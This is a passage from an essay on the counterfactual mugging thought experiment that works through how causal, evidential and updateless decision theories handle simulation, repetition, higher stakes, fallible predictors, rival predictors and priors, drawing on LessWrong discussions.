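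However, you don't need to be sure that the predictor simulates people. Let *q* be the probability that it does so and that the simulations are conscious. If they aren't, then you, being conscious, can't be one of them. A conscious simulation hears the request with probability 0.5 × *q*, and the real you hears it with probability 0.5, so your credence in being simulated is *q*/(1 + *q*). Paying is better if

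*q* × $10,000 > $100,

which means that *q* only has to be more than 1%. If *q* is 10%, your credence in being simulated is 1 in 11, and paying is worth about $818. Someone who thinks functionalism is probably false, and that the predictor probably uses some other method, may still have a good causal reason to pay. To refuse on causal grounds, you have to be more than 99% sure that you are real.

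The argument gives a CDT agent a reason to pay only if the simulated payment causes the prize. Suppose the predictor uses some method other than simulation, but whenever the coin lands heads, your penniless friend Bill makes a copy of you and lets it hear a perfect imitation of the request. You again have a credence of 1/2 in being a copy, but paying Bill's imitation of the predictor has no effect on the real one. For a CDT agent, paying is therefore worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $0 = −$50. An EDT agent would still pay, because Bill's copying makes it unsure about the coin again, and paying is evidence that the real predictor forecast payment.

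### An agent that cares only about itself

A simulation that pays doesn't receive the $10,000, which goes to someone else. The predictor may switch the simulation off as soon as it answers. If you care only about your own future, you should refuse, because paying gains you nothing if you are the simulation and costs you $100 if you are real.

The argument's defender on LessWrong answered that doing what is best for yourself should mean doing what is best for everyone with your identity, including the person you are a copy of. A critic disagreed because he cared about continuity. He wouldn't want to be thrown into the sun, even if someone then simulated him perfectly. Neither seems to be wrong about the facts, but they want different things for themselves.

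You don't have to care much about the real you for paying to be worthwhile. If you value a dollar for the real you at a fraction *c* of a dollar for yourself, paying is better when *c* × $10,000 is more than $100, so *c* only needs to be above 1%. The problem doesn't arise if your aims are unselfish. If you would give the money to a famine charity, it makes no difference whether you or the real you donates it. Even someone who would normally refuse because they care only about what actually happens has a reason to pay in this case. If they are the simulation, the coin really did land heads, and paying will get the charity $10,000.

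### Are you the person or the algorithm?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, thinks it is a mistake to ask which copy you are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written that it seems strange that your choice could settle what a distant copy of you does. Soares replied that if two copies are in identical rooms having identical experiences, "you" refers to both, and there is no further fact about which one is really you.

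On this view, you don't need to estimate the probability that you are a simulation. In the $101 game, your algorithm gives the same answer wherever it runs. If that answer is "pay", it gains $100 on heads and loses $101 on tails, an average loss of $0.50 however many simulations the predictor runs.

Soares also separates the whole person from the part that makes the decision. He imagines a lesser predictor that can't tell what picture you would draw but can easily tell whether you would take one box. It doesn't need to copy your whole mind, only to reason correctly about your decision algorithm. Neal would probably object that people can reconsider after the forecast and reach a conclusion they didn't expect, so a nearly perfect predictor has to follow their thoughts in detail. Soares's description suits someone who, like him, has already settled on a way of deciding. He concedes that much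 more of a person takes part in the choice if they are still wavering over Newcomb's problem.

Carlsmith expected it to keep feeling magical to him, since he identifies with his whole self, and he suspected that the two of them would soon be arguing about the best way to talk. In Nesov's game, though, the choice of words affects who benefits. You collect on heads if you are the algorithm, but not if you are the whole person who has just heard "tails" from a predictor that simulates nobody.

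## Do repetition, higher stakes or a fallible predictor change the answer?

Nesov's predictor plays once, asks for $100 and never makes a mistake. Some of the first readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* thought details like these settled the matter. One said his answer depended entirely on whether there would be more rounds, and another would keep a promise to pay money but would never promise to commit murder. A change to the story matters to people who refuse to pay only if it affects what they get by paying after tails, not just what being a payer was worth before the toss.

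### Playing more than once

Over N rounds, each with a new coin toss and a predictor that is always right, a payer expects to gain $4,950 × N and a refuser gains nothing. Repetition also makes a payer very unlikely to lose money, because one toss that lands heads brings in $10,000, enough to cover a hundred payments of $100. For up to 100 rounds, a payer ends up behind only if every toss lands tails.

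| Rounds | Payer's expected gain | Chance that every toss lands tails | Payer's loss in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,950 | 1 in 2 | $100 |
| 2 | $9,900 | 1 in 4 | $200 |
| 5 | $24,750 | 1 in 32 | $500 |
| 10 | $49,500 | 1 in 1,024 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $99,000 | 1 in 1,048,576 | $2,000 |

Before the first toss, these are the prospects of someone who always pays. Once a toss has landed tails, a refuser cares whether paying this $100 will do any good, which depends on how the predictor makes its next forecast.

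If the predictor looks at your record, paying now makes later forecasts more favourable, so even a CDT agent will pay. Raising the chance of a favourable forecast in one later round by two percentage points is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100, the same as the payment, so any larger effect makes paying worthwhile. According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky argued for paying when the game recurs for this reason, and CDT seems to recommend this too.

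Nesov replied to one reader that the predictor need not consider your past choices. If it examines you afresh each time, refusing today won't count against you, and your later prospects depend on whether you will be a payer in those rounds. With nine rounds to come, you would expect $44,550 if you kept your $100 now and paid from the next round on, but $44,450 if you also paid now.

The reader objected that whatever reasoning leads you to refuse today will probably still be there tomorrow, so someone who refuses should expect to win about $0 in the later rounds, while someone who pays should expect $4,950 from each. Nesov called this a way of deceiving your future self into wanting something it doesn't want. The reader's argument treats paying as evidence of what you will do later, which gives an EDT agent a reason to pay. It gives a CDT agent a reason only if paying changes the agent, for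 instance by starting a habit.

Another reader treated the $100 as the cost of becoming a payer. If *p* is the chance of meeting the predictor again, paying is worth *p* × $4,950 − $100, so he would pay only if *p* was above about 2%. This calculation is right if paying now is the only way to become a payer. Someone who could start at the next meeting would save $100 by waiting, but someone who put it off at every meeting would never become a payer.

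Repetition also gives a CDT agent less reason to pay if it knows which round is the last. Suppose there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, the agent has no later forecast to improve, so it refuses, and a perfect predictor predicts this. Paying in the ninth round therefore can't improve the tenth forecast, so the agent refuses in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and the agent wins nothing where a payer would expect $49,500. One commenter pointed out that every real series of games must end, since the universe will end.

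The reader he was arguing with said that he couldn't tell when the last round would be, so the reasoning would never get started. This is a good answer if the predictor looks back. Suppose there is always a chance *c* of another round, and that refusing once would spoil every later forecast. The expected number of further rounds is *c* + *c*² + *c*³ + …, which equals *c*/(1 − *c*), so paying is better for a CDT agent if

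$4,950 × *c*/(1 − *c*) > $100.

This is true whenever *c* is above about 2%.

### A predictor everyone knows about

Yudkowsky observes that most people would pay a predictor that is a regular part of the world. This gives a different reason to pay, one that doesn't depend on meeting the predictor twice. Suppose the predictor plays once with each resident of a town, on their fortieth birthday, and everybody has known this since childhood. Paying can't improve a later forecast, since there isn't one. But half of the payers in town have received $10,000 and none of the refusers has, so parents would surely bring up their children to pay.

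A resident of this town can see that the predictor is real and keeps its word, and has decades to bind themselves to paying. But that doesn't make the payment itself profitable, and a CDT agent that got tails without having bound itself would still refuse.

Neither reason applies to Nesov's own story, because you play only once and have no warning before the toss.

A refuser may doubt that anyone could be certain the game will never be repeated. Someone who thinks a repeat is more than 2% likely, and that paying now will make them someone who would pay then, has a good causal reason to pay. But that person is rejecting Nesov's premise that the game won't be repeated.

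Expected utility also applies to choices made only once. The student in Schwarz's textbook sits her exam a single time, and studying still has the higher expected utility. Refusers usually accept the $4,950 expected value for a single game too, before the coin lands. So one commenter can't be quite right in suspecting that the whole problem is that the deal is offered only once, because expected utility implicitly assumes many trials.

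Another commenter thought that people who design artificial agents would learn more from the repeated game than from Nesov's, since an agent has to make more than one decision. That may be true, but the repeated game is easier because a payer who has just lost $100 can still win later, whereas in Nesov's game the payer could have gained only if the coin had landed the other way.

### Fifteen lives

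In the 2009 discussion, one reader raised the stakes on both sides of the bet. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor might have explained how to build a safe artificial general intelligence, but it landed tails, and the predictor now asks you to murder fifteen people. Someone immediately raised the stakes again. In that version, the predictor would have filled ten regions the size of the observable universe with the best future humanity could wish for if the coin had landed heads, and on tails it asks you to blow up the region we live in.

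Some readers replied that anyone who seems to be in this situation should first doubt their own sanity, because they are more likely to have gone insane than to have really received such a request from a predictor. Others said this avoids the question, since you can still ask what a sane person should do. One said that anyone who reasons this way should have doubted their sanity as soon as any such predictor appeared, whatever it asked for.

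We can calculate how much doubt about the request would make paying the worse plan. Let *g* be the proportion of such requests that come from a real predictor rather than a swindler or a delusion. For each real request after tails, there is on average one toss that lands heads and wins a payer the prize. Before the toss, planning to pay is therefore better than planning to refuse if *g* × prize > price. In Nesov's game, more than 1% of the requests have to be real.

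One reader noticed that a man in a robe and mask could promise $1,000,000 instead of $10,000. Paying would then be worthwhile even if only 0.01% of such men were honest. But a swindler never has to pay what he promises, so the bigger sum shouldn't make you more willing to pay him.

Multiplying the loss and the prize by the same number doesn't change the share of requests that must be real for complying to be the better plan. Doubt therefore matters more at high stakes only if real requests make up a smaller share of requests to commit murder than of requests for $100. That seems very plausible, because a person who believes that a superior being has ordered them to kill is nearly always deluded. But a large enough prize can outweigh even this doubt. If the secret would have saved eight billion people, complying is the better plan as long as more than about one request in 530 million is real.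 Few people who refuse because they might be deluded would change their minds on learning that the odds of the request being real were one in 100 million, so they probably also believe that it is wrong to kill on such a calculation.

One reader defended paying the $100 as a matter of integrity, the virtue of keeping your commitments. When Nesov asked whether he would also murder fifteen people to preserve his integrity, he answered that he would never have committed himself to murder.

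Someone who wouldn't kill fifteen people to save a million, even with no coin involved, has a moral objection that is independent of counterfactual mugging. They would also refuse before the toss, so their refusal isn't evidence about whether it is rational to honour a bet you would have accepted. One commenter defended such a refusal by arguing that you can't accuse somebody of going back on a bet without showing that they would have taken it.

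Nesov thought the stakes were irrelevant and that the problem had the same structure whether two cents or a trillion lives were at stake. If you would have wanted to be someone who complies, whatever makes it rational to hand over $100 also makes it rational to comply here. At least one reader accepted this and said he would kill the fifteen "of course", though he added that trusting the predictor with so much was a big assumption.

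I think Nesov is right about the structure, but raising the stakes does provide a test of sincerity.

Someone may say they would pay $100 only because losing $100 doesn't hurt much. If they refuse to pay a larger amount they would have agreed to before the toss, and have no moral objection to paying it, they were never convinced by the argument for paying.

Raising the prize without raising the payment tests the case for refusing. One reader of Nesov's story would keep the $100, but would hand it over if the predictor would otherwise have killed him on heads. Nesov asked the reader how he chose the point between $10,000 and his life at which he would start to pay. This is hard for a refuser to answer, because after tails the predictor will neither kill you nor give you $10,000. If only real outcomes count, the size of the prize or threat shouldn't matter.

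One commenter in the same exchange would keep the $100 if his other self stood to gain $10,000, but would probably give it up if the gain were $1,000,000. These choices are consistent if he values a dollar for his other self at between 0.01% and 1% of a dollar of his own.

### The most a payer should risk

So far we have valued every dollar equally, which is a poor assumption when the payment is a large part of what you own. One commenter on Nesov's post argued that he should refuse even the original deal, because each extra $100 of the $10,000 prize is worth less to him than the one before.

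A common way to represent this is logarithmic utility, on which every doubling of your wealth is worth the same to you. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 is then as good as going from $1,000,000 to $2,000,000. Let W be your wealth before the game, *b* the prize and *x* the price. Before the toss, you should want to be a payer if

0.5 × log(W + *b*) + 0.5 × log(W − *x*) > log(W).

Doubling both sides and combining the logarithms turns this into (W + *b*) × (W − *x*) > W². Solving for the price gives

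*x* < W*b*/(W + *b*).

If you have $10,000 and the prize is $10,000, the highest acceptable price is $5,000. Someone who valued every dollar equally would accept any price below $10,000.

| Your wealth | Highest price for a $10,000 prize | Highest price for a $1,000,000 prize |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $909 | $999 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $9,901 |
| $100,000 | $9,091 | $90,909 |
| $1,000,000 | $9,901 | $500,000 |

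On these assumptions, the commenter's argument fails unless he is nearly destitute. With a price of $100 and a prize of $10,000, anyone who owns more than about $101 should want to be someone who pays. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* uses stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, which raise the cut-off to about $1,001.

The limit is always less than W, so a person with logarithmic utility never risks everything they have, however large the prize. Someone who valued regions of the universe in this way would refuse to blow up the only one we have, even for a 50% chance of ten more. They would refuse both before and after the toss, so a UDT agent with these values would also refuse.

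### A predictor that makes mistakes

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*, whether you are a payer or a refuser. On heads, a payer now wins the prize only if the forecast is right, and a refuser wins it if the forecast is wrong. Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

- payer: 0.5 × *q* × prize − 0.5 × price
- refuser: 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × prize

Paying is the better policy if the first is larger than the second. Doubling both and moving the refuser's prize to the other side gives (2*q* − 1) × prize > price, so

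*q* > 1/2 + price/(2 × prize).

With Nesov's sums, paying has the higher expected value if the predictor's accuracy is above 1/2 + 100/20,000, or 50.5%. At that accuracy, both policies are worth $2,475. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, a payer expects $3,950 and a refuser $1,000. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* found the same threshold for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the big prize is a hundred times the small one.

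Another commenter said that you should commit to paying if there is at least a 1% chance that the predictor is both right and trustworthy. This is consistent with the 50.5% figure, because the 1% figure applies if a predictor that fails gives nobody a prize, while the 50.5% figure applies if its mistakes sometimes reward refusers. A predictor that knows the answer 1% of the time and guesses by tossing a coin the other 99% is right in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5% of cases.

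A predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading, though. One reader planned to try the game on friends, but never did, and expected 59% of them to pay. Had he simply forecast "pays" for everyone, he might have been right 59% of the time, well above the threshold. But refusers would have won the prize as often as payers, so refusing would have been the better policy. As in Dai's program, paying is the better policy only if being a payer raises the chance of a forecast of payment by more than one percentage point. Someone very good at seeming sincere may therefore do better by refusing, even if the predictor reads most people well.

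One commenter imagined a predictor that bases its forecast only on what you wrote on the forum a month earlier. Such forecasts could be fairly accurate on average, because most people do what they say they will do. But your decision now wouldn't change what you had written, so the commenter advised arguing in public that you would pay and then refusing. An FDT agent could agree, because its present decision doesn't determine the forecast unless the same reasoning produced the old comment.

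A predictor's accuracy makes no difference to someone who refuses to pay after seeing tails, but in some games the payer's difficulty arises because the predictor makes mistakes. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky mentions one from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can see into the big box. The box contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor forecasts that you would take it alone whether it looked full or empty, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time.

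If you have that policy, you expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. In about one game in a hundred, though, the predictor will leave the box empty by mistake, and your policy then requires you to leave the other $1,000 behind and get nothing. Someone who would take the $1,000 if the box were empty, but leave it if the box were full, expects only 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. Like tails in Nesov's game, the predictor's mistake puts you in a situation where the winning policy costs you money. With a perfect predictor, people with that policy would never see an empty box.

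### The friend who bought a losing ticket

Friends are fallible predictors too. For example, your friend Bob spent $100 on a lottery ticket for you that had an even chance of winning $10,000. The ticket lost, and he wants you to repay him.

Whether this is the same game as Nesov's depends on whether Bob would have handed over the winnings only if you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. As one reader noticed, the story leaves that out.

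Suppose Bob would have bought the ticket and given you any winnings whether or not you would repay him. Before the draw, someone who always repays him expects 0.5 × $9,900 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,900. Someone who repays him only if the ticket wins expects 0.5 × $9,900 = $4,950. Leaving friendship aside, even a person who follows the best advance plan would keep the $100 after a loss. The intuition that you owe Bob the money must then come from gratitude or from wanting to keep him as a friend.

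Suppose Bob buys tickets only for people he expects to repay him. If he is a good judge, someone who wouldn't repay him never gets a ticket, so never gets a bill. This is closer to Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver rescues only a hitchhiker who is going to pay. In Nesov's game, refusers are asked for money just as often as payers.

The story matches Nesov's only if Bob buys the ticket anyway, and then keeps the winnings if he thinks you would have left him with the loss. That would be reasonable, since a person who wouldn't have shared the risk has a weak claim to the prize. Repaying Bob would be the better policy as long as he is right about you at least slightly more than half the time.

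Another of Nesov's readers thought cases like this were the real point of the puzzle. We don't meet perfect predictors, but we do like to have friends who would give us $1,000 in a once-in-a-lifetime emergency because they believe we would do the same for them. Someone replied that you might need your friend's help one day, so you would be considering a real future possibility and not only a counterfactual one.

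### A card game with an ordinary opponent

The card game in *Embedded Agency* has the same structure as Nesov's problem, but no superhuman predictor or one-sided gift. Alice can show her card or hide it from Bob, who is in the next room and can't read her face. Bob then states the probability *p* that her card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars.

Bob has his own reason to be honest. He loses *p*² if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high. If he thinks the chance of a high card is *t*, his expected loss is *t* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *t*) × *p*², which is smallest when *p* = *t*. It is therefore enough to assume that Bob wants to lose as little as possible and understands how Alice thinks, without also stipulating that he is honest.

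| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both cards | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show low, hide high | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide low, show high | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show both cards | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |

If her policy treats the two cards differently, Bob can tell which one she has. A company that denies every false rumour of a merger has the same problem, because people will take its first "no comment" as confirmation.

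Choosing at random doesn't help Alice either. Suppose she shows a low card half the time and always hides a high one. When Bob sees no card, the chance that her card is high is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and Alice loses 4/9 of a dollar. Bob sees no card three times out of four, so her average loss is 33¢.

A low card corresponds to tails in Nesov's version. Hiding it costs Alice 25¢, but being someone who would hide a low card saves her 75¢ when the card is high. The average benefit is 0.5 × 75¢ − 0.5 × 25¢ = 25¢. The prize is only three times the price, compared with a hundred times in Nesov's, so hiding a low card is worthwhile only if Bob knows Alice fairly well.

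Suppose Bob isn't certain whether Alice hides both cards or shows low ones, but gives probability *q* to the truth. If he gives probability *h* to her hiding both and then sees no card, the chance of a high card is 1/(1 + *h*). There are two cases:

- If Alice hides both cards, *h* = *q*, and she loses 1/(1 + *q*)² every time.
- If she shows low cards, *h* = 1 − *q*, and she loses 1/(2 − *q*)² half the time.

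Hiding both is better when *q* is above about 76%. An old friend could easily be that confident about Alice's habits.

By the time Alice sees a low card, however, Bob has already formed his opinion of her, so if she is a CDT agent she shows the card. She would have done better to commit visibly, before the draw, to keeping her cards hidden. If she first hears the rules with a low card already in her hand, she is in the same position as the person whom Nesov's predictor asks for $100, except that keeping the card hidden, as she would have promised to do, would cost her only 25¢.

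## From which earlier point of view should a payer judge the deal?

Defenders of paying say you should do what you would have committed to before the toss. But the person in Nesov's story learns the rules only after the toss, so what they would have committed to depends on how much you imagine their earlier self knew.

| What the imagined earlier self knows | What it would commit to | Why |
|---|---|---|
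| The rules, but not how the coin lands | Paying | Being a payer is worth $4,950 on average |
| Neither the rules nor the result | It depends | It has to weigh this predictor against others that might reward refusers |
| Both the rules and the result | Refusing | Paying loses $100 for certain |

The person in the story was once in the second position and is in the third when the predictor asks for the money. The usual argument for paying relies on the first position, which they never occupied.

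One participant in a LessWrong exchange argued that we do occupy the first position, since anyone who reads Nesov's story and wonders what to do knows the rules and regards both results of the coin toss as possible. Decision theory is thinking we do now to guide our later choices, the participant said, so we should judge the deal as it looks to us now. The other participant replied that this settled the question by definition, and that we could just as easily imagine facing the predictor today with no time to prepare.

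The first participant's argument is a good reason for readers to decide now that they will pay. But a reader who does so and later meets the predictor will have made an ordinary commitment beforehand. The argument is weaker for someone who had never thought about such games before the predictor appeared.

### A predictor that rewards refusers

Someone who knows neither the rules nor the result has to consider every predictor they might meet, including No-mega, who rewards people for being refusers. Being a payer is the better policy only if Nesov's predictor is more than about twice as likely as No-mega, however unlikely both are.

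In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, Yudkowsky replied that he would have no reason to refuse Nesov's predictor unless he knew about No-mega. He would therefore win No-mega's prize for refusing only if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about it. On this view, whether you should pay the $100 can depend on whether you have heard of No-mega, even if you will never meet it.

Another reader thought No-mega stops mattering once you meet Nesov's predictor, because you then know which of the two you have met. A critic answered that payers can't use this reply, because their argument depends on not updating. If you go by your beliefs before you met anyone, No-mega counts. If you go by your present beliefs, you can rule out No-mega, but you can also rule out heads, so paying just loses $100. To reach the payer's answer, you have to update on the fact that Nesov's predictor is real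 but not on the fact that the coin fell tails, although you learned both at once.

Dai used an urn of red and white balls to show that people who never update can still respond sensibly to most evidence, because their response usually changes nothing in the worlds where they would have seen something else. In a November 2020 LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that No-mega similarly becomes irrelevant once you have met Nesov's predictor.

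But in a world where Nesov's predictor never appears, No-mega pays you for what you would have done if it had. Your answer to Nesov's predictor therefore affects what you receive in No-mega's world as well as in the world where the coin lands heads, and a UDT agent has to count both. If the agent started out thinking that the two predictors were equally likely, it has to refuse to pay Nesov's predictor, for the sake of a prize it knows it will never receive. A payer can't dismiss that as absurd, because payers also hand over $100 for the sake of a prize they know they will never receive.

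### How likely is the rival?

The 2020 discussion began with a LessWrong user who had changed their mind about Nesov's game many times and wanted to keep the $100 without abandoning UDT. The user assigned a probability of 1/2 to No-mega, who gives refusers $10,000, 1/4 to Nesov's predictor with heads, and 1/4 to Nesov's predictor with tails. Being a payer is then worth 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475, while being a refuser is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. With these probabilities, a UDT agent refuses.

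The user noticed that this resembles a standard reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. The reply is that there might be a god who rewards disbelief.

One respondent called the argument essentially right and concluded that you can't say what a UDT agent will do until you specify its prior, which matters much more for UDT than for CDT or EDT. When people say that UDT agents pay, they are assuming a prior that contains Nesov's game and nothing that favours refusing. The respondent still thought that making this assumption was the most useful way to ask the question, provided people remember they are making it.

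Another reader objected that the same argument could support any answer to any puzzle. You could invent a No-mega who gives $50,000 to people who pay, or one who rewards people for betraying their partners in a prisoner's dilemma. When we discuss other theories, we ignore far-fetched possibilities, such as a refrigerator falling from the sky onto the experiment. If we did include every imaginable rival, their rewards would favor different choices and roughly cancel out, leaving only the predictor in the story to consider.

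This reader then proposed judging the game from an imagined state of knowledge that includes the rules but not the result, even though nobody in the story is ever in that state. The reader admitted that UDT gives no reason to forget the coin's result while remembering the game, but recommended doing so because it makes the problem possible to calculate. A refuser can reply that remembering both makes the calculation even easier, since you only have to compare −$100 with $0.

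A better reason to give No-mega less weight is that its description should be longer, since it has to mention Nesov's predictor. Under the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit (binary digit) in the shortest description of a world halves that world's probability. One commenter supposed that the difference might be 100 bits, which would make No-mega about 10³⁰ times less likely. Two bits would be enough, because they would make it four times less likely and the payer needs only a factor of about two.

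This argument is less secure than it looks, because the length of a description depends on the language you write it in. A rival also doesn't have to mention Nesov's predictor. A god who rewards people for never giving money to strangers would have the same effect, and doesn't seem much harder to describe than a predictor who tosses coins and rewards hypothetical generosity.

Experience might provide a better answer. The LessWrong participant who said that we occupy the first position also argued that an agent can't simply find itself in a decision problem. If it is confident that it faces Nesov's predictor, it must have learned this somehow, perhaps by watching others play or hearing about the game from a reliable witness. It could learn from the same experience that such predictors exist and No-megas don't. An agent with no experience might reasonably do anything.

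This is plausible for someone who learns about predictors long before meeting one. But it means judging the deal from a point of view that already includes some experience, so the payer still has to say when to stop learning. An agent that never updates on anything can't rely on such experience. A comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT* suggests that a UDT agent with a broad prior probably won't learn at all, because some odd part of its prior will make it obey imaginary gods.

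Another reader doubted that this problem was special to UDT. An ordinary agent that updates might also start out convinced that a god who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. This objection holds for gods whose existence nobody can test. But when there is evidence that a god doesn't exist, an updating agent can stop believing in it, whereas a UDT agent may go on obeying a god it knows doesn't exist if that god would have rewarded its obedience in another world.

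### Does the coin have to be random?

The payer's calculation gives heads a weight of one half. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* examines where this number comes from by replacing the coin with an urn containing one marble, either red or blue. If the marble is red, the predictor gives you a prize only if it predicted that you would have paid had the marble been blue. The marble is blue, and you value the prize and the payment equally.

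With equal stakes, being a payer is the better policy only if red was more likely than blue. But you have been investigating the marble for years, and your estimate has changed several times. Without your knowledge, other people have been betting on its colour in a prediction market, where prices reflect the bettors' combined opinion. Suppose you thought red was 60% likely at age twenty and 45% likely at thirty, and the last market price before the predictor looked was 52%. Paying is the better policy by your estimate at twenty and by the market price, but refusing is better by your estimate at thirty.

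One reader answered that the coin and the marble are equally random as long as you don't know the result. Nesov's coin is deterministic, so a payer has to agree that ignorance is enough to give heads some weight. The reader conceded that it is hard to say which kinds of ignorance should count, but said that looking into the urn after the predictor has announced the colour makes no difference.

This difficulty is easy to miss with a fair coin, because nearly everyone gives heads a probability of one half at every moment before the toss. With the marble, the answer depends on whose estimate you use and when they made it. The difficulty matters less when the prize is much bigger than the price. With Nesov's sums, being a payer is the better policy if you give the winning side more than a 1 in 101 chance, so you would favor paying whether you used your estimate at twenty or at thirty.

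The same reader pointed out that courts face this question too. A judge deciding whether a doctor was negligent has to ask how likely the complication seemed beforehand, which is hard to do fairly once you know the patient died. But the doctor made a decision before the complication, so the judge can ask what the doctor knew then. The person in Nesov's story made no decision before the toss, so there is no obvious earlier moment to judge from.

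### How far back should you go?

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* separates several reasons for following a plan that ignores what you have learned. These reasons support judging the deal from different earlier points of view, and some don't apply to someone who is "born into" the problem, meaning that they first hear of the game after the coin lands tails.

| Reason for ignoring the result | Point of view it supports | Does it apply if you first hear of the game after tails? |
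|---|---|---|
| You committed yourself in advance | The moment when you made the commitment | No |
| You care about what happens in other possible worlds | A prior that still includes those worlds | Yes, if you think it likely enough that a version of you got heads in one of them |
| You might be the predictor's simulation | Your present one | Yes |

Your reason for paying therefore determines which predictors you should pay. The first reason can't justify paying in Fallenstein's blue-sky example, for instance, because nobody could have made a commitment in time. But if you care about the people who would have lived under a green sky, you may still have a reason to pay.

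The post's remaining reason for adopting UDT is that every other theory seems to fail. Its author thinks this reason is strongest against theories that rely on self-locating beliefs, but notes that nobody knows how to choose a UDT agent's prior.

Anthony DiGiovanni defends updating in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). On his view, you should take the best available action given what you now believe. Before the toss, you should commit to paying if you can, because committing is one of the available actions. If you are born into the problem, you have no commitment to keep, and the world in which the coin landed heads doesn't exist. Brian Hedden defended a related position, time-slice rationality, in 2015.

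DiGiovanni accepts that this can be expensive, as in a betting version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Before a fair coin decides how often Beauty will wake, researchers offer her a bet that wins $15.20 if they wake her once and loses $14.90 if they wake her twice. She accepts because it is worth 15 cents on average. Each time she wakes, they offer her another bet that loses $19.90 if they wake her once and wins $5.10 if they wake her twice.

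Suppose she updates as a thirder, giving a probability of 1/3 to being woken only once, and follows EDT, so she expects to make the same choice at each waking. The second bet then seems worth 1/3 × (−$19.90) + 2/3 × 2 × $5.10, or about 17 cents, so she accepts it too. She ends up losing $4.70 whether they wake her once ($15.20 − $19.90) or twice (−$14.90 + 2 × $5.10).

DiGiovanni says that Beauty should commit in advance not to take both bets, but that if she hasn't, she should accept the second one. When she wakes, she thinks that bet is favourable, and it is too late to make the earlier plan. This advice is harder to accept than refusing to pay Nesov's predictor, because Beauty loses money however the coin lands. But it is consistent, and anyone who rejects it has to explain why a plan Beauty never made should bind her.

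A commenter under DiGiovanni's post tried to do so. Suppose you aren't yet sure that you should stop updating, so you resolve that if you ever decide to stop, you will go by your present beliefs rather than the ones you have then. When you do stop, you might reflect that your fifteen-year-old self would have made the same resolution if he had known about the idea. He failed to make it only by accident, so you might as well act as if he had.

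The commenter didn't claim to know how far back this reasoning should go, and it could reach beliefs you held as a small child. DiGiovanni replied that he saw no mistake to correct. A hypothetical earlier self might wish you had followed a different plan, but that isn't your point of view. Another reader asked whether you would want your ten-year-old self to be able to settle your decisions for ever.

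A payer could choose a later starting point, such as yesterday, but needs a better reason than that it gives the desired answer. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni describes a friend who feels sure that he should play a dice game. The rules are too complicated for him to work out the odds, so he gives the winning outcomes a higher probability because that makes playing sensible. DiGiovanni argues that a strong feeling about what to do can help you look for reasons but isn't itself a reason. DiGiovanni doesn't apply this to Nesov's game, but a payer chooses probabilities much as the friend does if they adopt the point of view of someone who knew the rules but not the toss merely because it recommends paying. A refuser who trusts their present beliefs only because handing over $100 feels absurd makes a similar mistake.

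### Updating on some things and not others

You can also take a position between updating on everything and updating on nothing. One LessWrong commenter suggested that you might care less about worlds you have ruled out, but still care somewhat. Let *w* be the weight you give to the heads world, compared with 1 for the real one. Paying is then better if *w* × prize > price. With Nesov's price of $100 and prize of $10,000, *w* only has to be above 1%. If the prize were $101, an agent that never updated would still pay, but someone with a *w* of 95% would refuse.

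This weight might also fade with time. Suppose the predictor comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same toss, which would have earned a payer $10,000 a week if it had landed heads. A UDT agent pays every week forever. Someone whose concern for the heads world began at full strength and halved each week would pay seven times, then stop at the eighth request, when *w* would be 1/128, below the break-even point of 1%. That seems a humane compromise, but nothing in the game determines whether the weight should halve each week or each year.

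Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that no choice of what to ignore is best for everyone. His main example is the game of Chicken, in which each of two players wants the other to give way, and the worst result is that neither does. If you wait to see what your opponent does, you avoid that result, but an opponent who knows this will refuse to give way. If you commit to standing firm before you learn anything, you may frighten your opponent into yielding. But if each player thinks the other will probably yield, both may commit to standing firm and get the worst result.

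Soto asked whether highly intelligent AI systems would cooperate just because they ignored what they had learned, and concluded that they might not. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent has no reason to fear information, since it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the past self still has to decide which responses to allow. It decides using its prior, so two agents with different priors may choose plans that clash.

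Another comment under Soto's post challenged the claim that agents who update are inconsistent. Under the standard philosophical theory of sophisticated choice, you predict what you will want later and plan around it. A sophisticated chooser never plans to pay Nesov's predictor and then backs out, because they know from the start that they wouldn't pay. A reply pointed out that they would still want to rewrite themselves as payers if they heard the rules before the toss.

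The most definite proposal in that discussion was to ignore what you observe but update on what you work out by thinking. An agent that does this pays Nesov's predictor, because it learns by observation that the coin fell tails. It also never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubted there is a sharp line between observing and calculating. The proposer thought the line was clear enough for an agent with a definite source of observations, but accepted that the agent would do badly if the predictor used a calculation instead of a coin.

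## What changes when the coin is a digit of pi?

Six months after his original story, Nesov replaced the coin with a calculation. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (September 2009), a predictor tells you it has just found out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, which corresponds to the coin landing tails, it asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would pay when the digit is even.

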